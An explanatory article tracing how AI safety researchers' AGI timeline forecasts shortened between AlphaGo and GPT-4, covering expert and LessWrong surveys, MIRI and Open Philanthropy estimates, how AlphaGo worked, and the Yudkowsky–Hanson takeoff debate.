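# How AGI timelines in the AI safety community shortened from AlphaGo to GPT-4, and what this did to hopes of a technical solution arriving first

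## What is an AGI timeline, and what did safety researchers expect before AlphaGo?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. Timelines matter most to researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their worry is largely that someone may build a very capable AI system before anyone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system pursue what its makers intend. The later AGI arrives, the more time researchers have to solve that problem.

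Between 2016 and 2023, many of these researchers moved their estimates from mid-century or later to the 2030s or earlier, and some lost hope that a technical solution would be ready in time. The period begins with the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and ends with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and its language model GPT-4. How far each person's estimate moved depends on what it was in 2016 and on what exactly they were forecasting.

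### A distribution, not a date

An AGI timeline is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when AGI will arrive, including some chance that it never does. It can be written as a curve F(t), the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. People usually quote a timeline as a single year, normally the median, which is the year m at which F(m) = 1/2 and AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

The median doesn't show how a forecaster spreads probability across the years. Ada and Ben are two imaginary forecasters in 2016. Ada thinks AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, given that it has not come yet, so her probability of AGI within n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Ben thinks AGI needs decades of accumulated work, and his forecast is a bell curve centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of 11.5 years.

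| Probability of AGI by | 2026 | 2036 | 2050 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 18% | 33% | 50% | 73% |
| Ben | 2% | 11% | 50% | over 99% |

Ada and Ben would both answer "2050" if a survey asked for their median. But Ada gives AGI within ten years about ten times the probability Ben does, and she gives a 27% chance to dates after 2080, which Ben almost rules out. Someone deciding whether to start a fifteen-year research program should care much more about the 2026 and 2036 columns than about the median.

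Real forecasts differ in the same way. The research group Epoch AI collected ten timelines in one review. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers had a median of 2059 and 12% by 2030. A model of when scientists could simulate a whole human brain on a computer had a median of 2064 and 1% by 2030. (Epoch filled some gaps in its table by fitting curves, so the small percentages are rough.)

"Timelines shortened" can mean that the median forecast moved earlier, or that the estimated chance of AGI within the next decade or two rose while the median stayed about the same. The near-term chance often matters more for safety planning, but forecasters report it less frequently than the median.

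### AGI, HLMI and TAI

Timelines are also hard to compare because people attach them to different events. AGI is the least precisely defined of the common targets, since one forecaster might take "the full range of intellectual work" to mean passing a long conversation test and another might take it to mean running a laboratory.

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016) used it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have tied their questionnaire to particular groups. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and later conceded that they should have said what "most" meant. The surveys that the research project AI Impacts began in 2016 kept the abbreviation but set a higher standard, under which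 HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI dates from Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey and from the AI Impacts surveys therefore refer to different milestones.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effects, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology. Second, they could do the jobs that made up the majority of full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Third, an AI-centered technology such as surveillance could itself drive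 the transition.

Karnofsky meant TAI to be easier to reach than AGI in most respects. An AI that sped up science as much as the Industrial Revolution sped up technology would count even if it could not manage a restaurant. Forecasters should therefore usually give TAI at least as high a probability by any given year as AGI. They should usually also give AGI a higher probability than HLMI in the later AI Impacts sense, which includes manual work and requires low cost. This ordering does not always hold, because a machine that could do most jobs at ten thousand dollars an hour would be HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition, which does not mention price, but would fail Karnofsky's employment test.

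A funder's forecast of 2036 for TAI may therefore be consistent with a survey's forecast of 2050 for HLMI. The safest way to track changes over time is to compare one group's answers to the same question.

### Who was forecasting

The safety community was small in these years. Its oldest organization was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 Singularity Summit. Another was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom worked. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then incubating the Open Philanthropy Project, which would become a major funder of the field. A wider circle of people read and wrote on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. *Timeline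 of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the forum's creation, and the formation of the modern "rationalist" community, to 2006–2009.

Later sources of timelines include forecasting platforms, of which Metaculus is the best known. A platform posts a question with written criteria for settling it, users enter probabilities that they can revise, and the site combines these into a running forecast. The result is a nearly continuous record, though the participants change over time. Metaculus users have a good record on questions that have been settled, but, as Epoch AI notes, it is too early to say the same of their long-range AI forecasts. For the years before AlphaGo, the evidence is mostly surveys and essays.

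### The expert surveys

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known survey of the period in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They contacted 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
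| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 was widely quoted, but it is a bit misleading. Three of the four groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The AGI conference attendees, who had already decided that general AI was worth pursuing directly, pulled the overall figure down because they made up 42% of the replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) raised this objection, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the AGI group had been the most eager to answer. Müller and Bostrom had also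 organized or hosted the conferences that the first two groups came from, so those respondents knew who was asking.

The medians leave out the 28 people (16.5% of the total) who answered "never" for the 90% date. Counting them as very late answers would make the 2075 figure later.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about takeoff, the period between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them. Their question was how soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, though the median among the most-cited authors was only 50% for thirty years. The typical expert thus expected HLMI around mid-century, and quite possibly decades more before anything vastly smarter. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an "extremely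 bad" long-run outcome, which the survey defined as existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8%.

Smaller surveys from the same years gave similar dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI as 2040 at a 2009 AGI conference and 2035 in a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The median at a 2011 conference run by the Future of Humanity Institute was 2050. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* reports that a quarter of the respondents there named 2040 or earlier and a quarter named 2080 or later. These surveys each covered a few dozen people, mostly at events for enthusiasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

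Attendees at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, a group less sympathetic to the idea of AGI, answered quite differently. Organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. The wording probably explains some of this skepticism, since "every other aspect" can include consciousness. Many of those present were also students.

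### The LessWrong surveys

LessWrong's surveys of its readers are the nearest thing to a pre-AlphaGo series of forecasts from the wider safety community. LessWrong asked readers when they expected the Singularity, a loose term for the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and starts to improve itself. *2014 Survey Results* reports a median date of 2090 among 1,177 answers. A quarter of respondents said 2060 or earlier, and a quarter said 2150 or later.

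That is at least forty years later than the dates in the expert surveys, though these readers took AI risk seriously. Their dates had also been getting later, from a median of 2067 in the 2009 round to 2080 in the 2011 round, so the changes after 2016 did not continue a steady trend toward earlier dates.

The series should be read with caution. The number of respondents grew more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011, so the later medians partly reflect newcomers. Only 42 of the 1,503 people who took the 2014 survey gave AI as their profession. Respondents also interpreted the question in two ways. Some gave the halfway year assuming a Singularity happens at all, while others gave the year by which it has probably happened. Someone who sees a 60% chance that a Singularity ever happens, and a 30% chance that it happens before 2070, would answer 2070 under the first interpretation but a much later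 year, perhaps by centuries, under the second. A few skeptics who used the second interpretation could move the upper end of the results considerably.

### What MIRI's people thought

In May 2013, MIRI published *When Will AI Be Created?* by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. He was unimpressed by the surveys because most had sampled enthusiasts. He also doubted that expertise helps much, because experts learn to predict well when they get regular feedback, and nobody gets feedback on the first creation of AI. Armstrong and Sotala had reached a similar view in *How We're Predicting AI*, after finding that experts contradicted one another in a database of 95 past predictions.

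Extrapolation looked better to Muehlhauser in principle. He recalled that participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One of them named the right year, 1997, and twenty-eight guessed later. People who extended the trend in chess performance got it almost exactly right. But general intelligence had no comparable trend to measure. Hardware was improving predictably, while software improved irregularly, and he thought AI probably needed "fundamental mathematical insights", whose timing is hard to predict. He listed events that could throw off any forecast, including a "Sputnik moment" that set off a race between governments. He also named natural language processing as an area where progress had already become harder, though language models would do much to shorten timelines a few years later.

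Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. In terms of F, the probability should be under 70% by 2043 and over 30% by 2113. He thought these limits constrained his forecast quite a lot. They do rule out the view of Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had suggested in a 2009 conversation that a few thousand years was a more reasonable guess. But they allow a median before 2043 or after 2113, since a person who gives AI a 65% chance by 2043 satisfies both limits, and so does a person who gives it a 35% chance by 2113.

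Opinion around MIRI ranged that widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, told Aaronson in 2009 that self-improving AI would come in the next one to ten decades. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same circle, said in 2013 that his median for loosely human-level AI was near the end of the century, and the average of several of his recent guesses was 2083. Yudkowsky was surprised and replied that ninety more years did not seem a reasonable median. The two had worked on the same problem for years but had apparently not compared their estimates closely.

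### The funder's starting point

Karnofsky published his statement on May 6, 2016, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It gave background on Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year, and left the reasons for that choice to a later post. He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or more.

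Karnofsky's estimate of "at least 10%" over the next two decades sets a minimum probability but doesn't give a median date. If the chance were the same every year and came to exactly 10% over 20 years, the median would fall around 2148. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050, which also fits his estimate. He wanted a threshold for action, and for that purpose the probability over the next two decades mattered most. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of becoming competitive with ordinary meat over the same period.

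Karnofsky looked at the surveys using *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), a study Open Philanthropy had commissioned for its investigation. He found that they supported his view, but he did not trust them much because he thought respondents were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three young machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were working with three other early-career researchers on a list of the types of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not seem clearly long, and no entry obviously required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, would need only one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope to produce transformative AI.

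The statement lists AlphaGo alongside image recognition and speech recognition among its examples of recent progress. Karnofsky called it debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone, given the investment and hardware behind it.

Karnofsky acknowledged that this evidence is hard for an outsider to check. The advisers were his friends and not a representative sample, and most of the conversations were not recorded. Still, the statement shows that in the spring of 2016 one important funder took seriously the possibility of TAI by 2036, mostly because of the previous five years of deep learning.

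### The plan to build a safe AI first

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, the founders originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called the Friendly AI problem.

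It still planned to build the AI. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to make a friendly AI and then making one. Other groups might one day build something dangerous, so a safe system had to exist first. He explained why he took the job on by saying, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

MIRI's official language had softened by 2013. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky revised the bylaws early that year and compromised on a mission statement, which Muehlhauser explained that June in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*. The new mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI would do research, raise awareness and advise others, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary, but he wrote that Yudkowsky still usually talked about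 MIRI or some equivalent group creating the AI.

Either version of the plan needed a lot of time, much of it for steps that had to be done in order. MIRI describes its main work from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities, including the one around LessWrong, that might produce people able to help. It did not turn mainly to what it called agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, until 2013. The mathematics would have to come before usable designs, and the designs before a working system. Researchers later used the phrase "serial time" for work like this, which extra people cannot speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. Spending six years on community building is sensible if AGI is forty years away, but it uses up a large part of the available time if AGI is fifteen years away.

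The plan also assumed that a small group could build AGI first, or at least have the theory ready for whoever did. MIRI had about $1 million a year, which would come to $30 million over thirty years. By the figures in Karnofsky's statement, Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. This gap mattered a great deal if, as Karnofsky thought possible, most of the remaining progress would come from extending deep learning with more researchers and hardware. It mattered less if Muehlhauser was right that AI depended on mathematical insights, which a few good people might find as easily as a large company.

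## Why did AlphaGo shorten timelines in 2016 and 2017?

DeepMind built AlphaGo mostly from techniques that AI researchers already knew, ran it on a lot of hardware, and beat a professional Go player about a decade sooner than people had expected. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagreed about how many new ideas AGI still needed, and the result bore directly on that question.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

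Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. If a player has about b legal moves each turn and a game lasts about d turns, there are roughly bᵈ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at 250 and d at 150 for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. That gives about 10³⁶⁰ sequences for Go and 10¹²⁴ for chess, both too many for any computer to check.

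Chess programs looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand. Go programmers had no formula good enough, so DeepMind trained neural networks for two jobs instead. A policy network suggests promising moves, so that the program can ignore most of the others. A value network estimates who is winning, so that the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. DeepMind built the whole system in four steps.

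1. **Imitating people.** DeepMind trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human expert's next move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor, which was right only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people.
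3. **Judging positions.** DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. An earlier attempt with complete human games had failed, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network simply memorized results.
4. **Searching.** During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the strongest Go programs already used. It runs many simulated continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that do well.

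In each simulation, AlphaGo picks the move a in position s with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. AlphaGo therefore tries moves the policy network favors early on, but their bonus shrinks with every visit, so whether it keeps trying them depends increasingly on their average results.

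When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it as (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one very fast game that the crude predictor plays out from there. Weighting the two equally (λ = 0.5) worked best. AlphaGo then updates Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, it plays the move it has visited most.

Human games were important to this version. The network trained to imitate human moves worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

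AlphaGo contained far less hand-written knowledge than IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions with a handcrafted formula, while AlphaGo learned to judge them through general-purpose training methods. AlphaGo also examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

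### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In that match, played in October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Fan held only the second of nine professional grades, so it was still unclear how AlphaGo would do against the world's best. In March it beat Lee Sedol, who held the highest grade, 4–1.

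Yudkowsky posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) during the third game of the match against Lee. He suggested that AlphaGo's apparent mistakes were good moves whose purpose human experts could not see. After AlphaGo played some plainly bad moves and lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated his argument, and settled on describing AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs".

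The speed of the improvement impressed Yudkowsky more. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to get from landing one person on Mars to overpopulating it.

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) list in *AlphaGo Zero* what else they removed. The program saw only the black and white stones, without the hand-made descriptions of the board that earlier versions used. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer played fast games to the end to evaluate positions. DeepMind kept the rules of Go and the tree search.

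AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves. It played itself using the search, trained its network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner, and then played again with the better network. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

| Version | Result | Hardware | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 176 GPUs | 3,100 |
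| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, the world number one | 4 TPUs | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Outperformed Master | 4 TPUs | Over 5,000 |

(GPUs are graphics chips, which also suit neural networks, and TPUs are Google's own chips for them. Elo ratings measure relative playing strength, and a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games.)

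The hardware column shows that later versions of AlphaGo were much stronger and ran on far fewer chips, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement just to more computing power. Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit for AlphaGo Zero to a better algorithm. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported on a *Nature* commentary by the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the result suggested that systems using reinforcement learning could do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

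### What MIRI concluded in April 2017

MIRI revised its timelines six months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, so its reasoning was based on earlier versions of AlphaGo. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely. It cited AlphaGo as a sign that AI could outperform top humans in areas like Go more easily than people might have expected, and "without any new conceptual breakthroughs".

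According to a footnote, AlphaGo mattered to MIRI because it showed that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as hard for people as professional Go, not because it was a large conceptual advance. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many significant conceptual breakthroughs AI needed to rival people in other domains.

A small change in the number of breakthroughs still needed for AGI can move a timeline a long way. Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs arrive at random, one every eight years on average. If AGI needs five more, the chance of all five arriving between 2017 and 2035 is about 8%. If it needs three, the chance is about 39%.

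MIRI revised its own timelines by less than that and didn't publish a number. Its research staff on average gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still put "medium-to-high probability" on scenarios without AGI by then, and they had no consensus on timelines. This is compatible with a rise from, say, 20% to 30%, and it doesn't show that MIRI's median was as early as 2035. Some of the staff already had short timelines. In 2013, three years before the Lee match, Yudkowsky had put his median at about 2035.

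AlphaGo was only one of four pieces of evidence that MIRI listed for shorter timelines, and MIRI called the list far from exhaustive. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would probably attract more talented people. AGI was getting more scholarly attention and had become the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory. Groups working toward AGI also showed clearer signs of profitability. These three developments were reasons to expect more effort toward AGI, but only AlphaGo was evidence about how much effort AGI would take. MIRI began to adjust its research and its relationships with the leading laboratories to suit the new estimate.

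### The Oxford exercise and the "timelines scare"

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave much more specific dates that same year, but nobody outside the institute saw them until 2025, when they came out in a dispute over who had been right. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and the Oxford branch of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) of having held badly mistaken timelines. He invited people to prove him wrong.

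Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at the institute, replied on December 22, 2025 that in 2017 he had asked many of its well-known staff, though not Bostrom, to draw F(t), the curve of their probability of AGI by each year. Their median years for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

The median of the eight dates is 2034, and Ord was among those who gave that date. He rightly called the median robust, since it stays at 2034 if any one person is removed. The average is about 2041 because of the two late dates. The participants did not see one another's curves during the exercise, so they weren't adjusting their answers to match, though colleagues at one institute had surely discussed the subject before.

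These figures are the best evidence that some safety researchers had short timelines well before GPT-3, but they are weaker evidence that AlphaGo shortened them. Ord published no pre-2016 answers from the same people, and he didn't give the participants' reasons. The institute's 2011 conference had produced a median of 2050, but from different people. Ord released the figures eight years later, to rebut a criticism of his own circle, and gave only the medians, without names or curves. He was reading from the original curves, so his memory can't be the main source of error. Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had recalled a day earlier that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years away, close to the 17 years Ord found.

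MacAskill's comment also referred to the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". As he remembered it, the main cause was "a couple of leading AI safety ML researchers" who had started to argue that AGI might be five years away. They argued that most of the progress would come from scaling, which means making existing systems larger. MacAskill now thinks they were remarkably insightful about the direction of AI but obviously too aggressive about the date. In his account, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which also taught itself chess and shogi, added to the alarm. Many other people then, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

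AlphaGo made people more receptive to an argument about scaling that a few researchers were already making in private. People dispute how far the listeners weighed that argument and how far they deferred to the people making it. This is hard to settle partly because some of the discussion was confidential. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembers a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous.

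### "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence"

Yudkowsky argued in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect any event to settle when AGI was coming. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

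Yudkowsky thought the students with company hesitated because they didn't want to look foolish. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI. Each advance would be open to dispute, and people waiting for a clear sign before working on alignment would keep waiting.

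One reason he gave was that inventions often look far off even to the people about to make them. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. People outside a leading project know less than the people in it, so he expected them to be even more surprised. He also argued that researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels forget that their tools will improve.

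Yudkowsky also doubted that confident skeptics were using any model of AI progress. At a conference, after most of a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other was scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best scores at the time were 50% to 60%, and a paper that came out soon afterward reported 70%.

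He asked whether AlphaGo was a sign that AGI was approaching. He thought people had mostly learned from Deep Blue that a computer can play chess well without techniques that generalize. AlphaGo looked to him like relatively general techniques applied to one game, which suggested that existing methods would go further toward generality than he had expected. He also became less impressed by the human brain's ability to learn. But he didn't claim to know that AGI would follow within ten years. He wrote that one would need to watch a thousand Earths develop AI to learn whether a Go championship reliably comes ten years before AGI.

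Yudkowsky's historical examples are a bit one-sided, because he picked technologies that did arrive soon after someone had called them distant. AI experts have also made the opposite mistake of thinking success was near, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had already been saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier. His examples support wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but they don't show that the median estimate should be early.

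Wider uncertainty can still raise the probability of AGI in the near term. If the essay had persuaded Ben, the imaginary forecaster with the narrow bell curve, to adopt Ada's flatter forecast, the probability he gave to AGI by 2026 would have risen about tenfold with no change in his median.

Yudkowsky himself didn't always stick to "I don't know". In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, though he said at the time that the bet wasn't very serious.

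### The argument with Robin Hanson

AlphaGo Zero revived an older debate about takeoff between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought powerful AI would need many specialized parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which many companies would develop and trade with one another. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the basic design, or "architecture", could matter much more. Their disagreement also bears on timelines, because a machine that needs thousands of separate parts will probably take longer to build than one that needs a few good ideas.

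In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a better player. One company had pulled far ahead of everyone else without buying components from other firms. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't seen this coming and had lost money betting against it.

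Hanson answered that computer science had produced many simple, general tools that do particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models, far better than people can by hand. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more good tool of this kind. Such tools had not brought AGI close, because most real problems require complicated combinations of them, and managing that complexity is the hard part. Average progress across all the things people do had been slow, and he estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

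One reader objected that Hanson was treating all tools as equal. AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of parts with a single network, the kind of simplification that his view made unlikely. Hanson granted that neither position was easy to refute, but he didn't see how anyone could learn much from one example about systems as broad as the human brain. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists what could change his mind, including examples of big, sudden innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero was arguably one of these, at least within Go, so the dispute is about whether a leap in one game counts as evidence against his view.

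Others in the community drew nearly the opposite lesson about takeoff from AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2016, one commenter concluded that AI research was more incremental and predictable than people had thought, and that a sudden leap by someone working in a garage was probably not the main danger. Another asked whether Yudkowsky had been wrong to bet against neural networks, and whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

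### How much could a board game show?

Go is unusually well suited to the methods DeepMind used. Silver and colleagues define the kind of game they are solving as one in which two players with exactly opposed interests see the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and the only reward comes at the end. Each of these conditions made the problem easier for AlphaGo.

Because Go's rules are complete, AlphaGo could work out exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves. A program that manages a company or designs a drug would have to guess the effects of its actions, and its errors would build up with every step it looked ahead. Go games were also easy to simulate, so DeepMind could generate 30 million separate games to train the value network, whereas nobody can run 30 million clinical trials. And every game ended in a clear win or loss, so DeepMind never had to decide what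 counted as playing well, while people often disagree about whether a government policy has succeeded, even decades later.

LessWrong users were arguing about these limits within days of DeepMind's announcement. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, one commenter thought the result mattered a great deal for Go but not very much for AGI. The core techniques were not especially new, and he doubted they would work well where chance and hidden information matter. Another pointed out that people can learn from a single example and cope with a changing world, which no neural network of the time could do.

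A third objection was that the optimistic argument "proves too much". Human champions use the same brain for checkers and chess as for Go, so people could have made the same argument that AGI was near when computers mastered those games. The best reply is Yudkowsky's point that AlphaGo's training methods were much less specific to Go than Deep Blue's methods were to chess. A defender of the result in the same thread added that the brain uses similar circuitry for vision and most other thinking, so a method that had worked first for images and then for Go might work for nearly everything.

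The most careful of the optimists claimed only that AlphaGo showed neural networks could match or beat people at any well-specified task with enough training data, and that the next hurdle was tasks with less data and vaguer goals. Even this drew the objection that getting enough data can be impossible. Someone modeling the American economy, for example, can't get more useful data by going back to the 1950s, because the economy has changed too much. Silver and Hassabis were similarly careful about where their methods might work next, and named "structured problems" such as protein folding.

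MIRI's inference therefore also depended on researchers being able to turn most of the remaining human abilities into tasks with plentiful data and a clear measure of success. AlphaGo was little evidence that they could, because Go already had both.

Suppose someone in 2015 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. If AlphaGo's success was twice as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2035 as in one where it doesn't, the estimate should rise to 33%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, because Go happens to suit neural networks, the estimate should rise to 23%. MIRI's "moderately higher probability" fits either answer. To reach even odds, which is about where Ord's colleagues were, AlphaGo's success would have to be four times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2035. A board game result seems unlikely to be such strong evidence, so the Oxford researchers probably either started with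 much shorter timelines or had other reasons for them.

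## What did GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws add?

Text prediction, like Go, offers plentiful data and a clear measure of success, and it turned out to involve surprisingly many other human abilities. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) picked up translation, question answering and some arithmetic mostly by predicting web pages. Between the two releases, OpenAI researchers also found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as models grew. Muehlhauser had complained in 2013 that general intelligence had no trend to extrapolate. To some people the new curve looked like the missing trend, though it only measured text prediction.

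### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and these models choose among about 50,000 of them. During training, a program checks which token came next in the text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer.

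Researchers measure the model's errors with a quantity called the loss:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared in position i. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Some papers instead report the perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. In this example it would be 10, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The loss can't reach zero on real text, because human writing isn't fully predictable.

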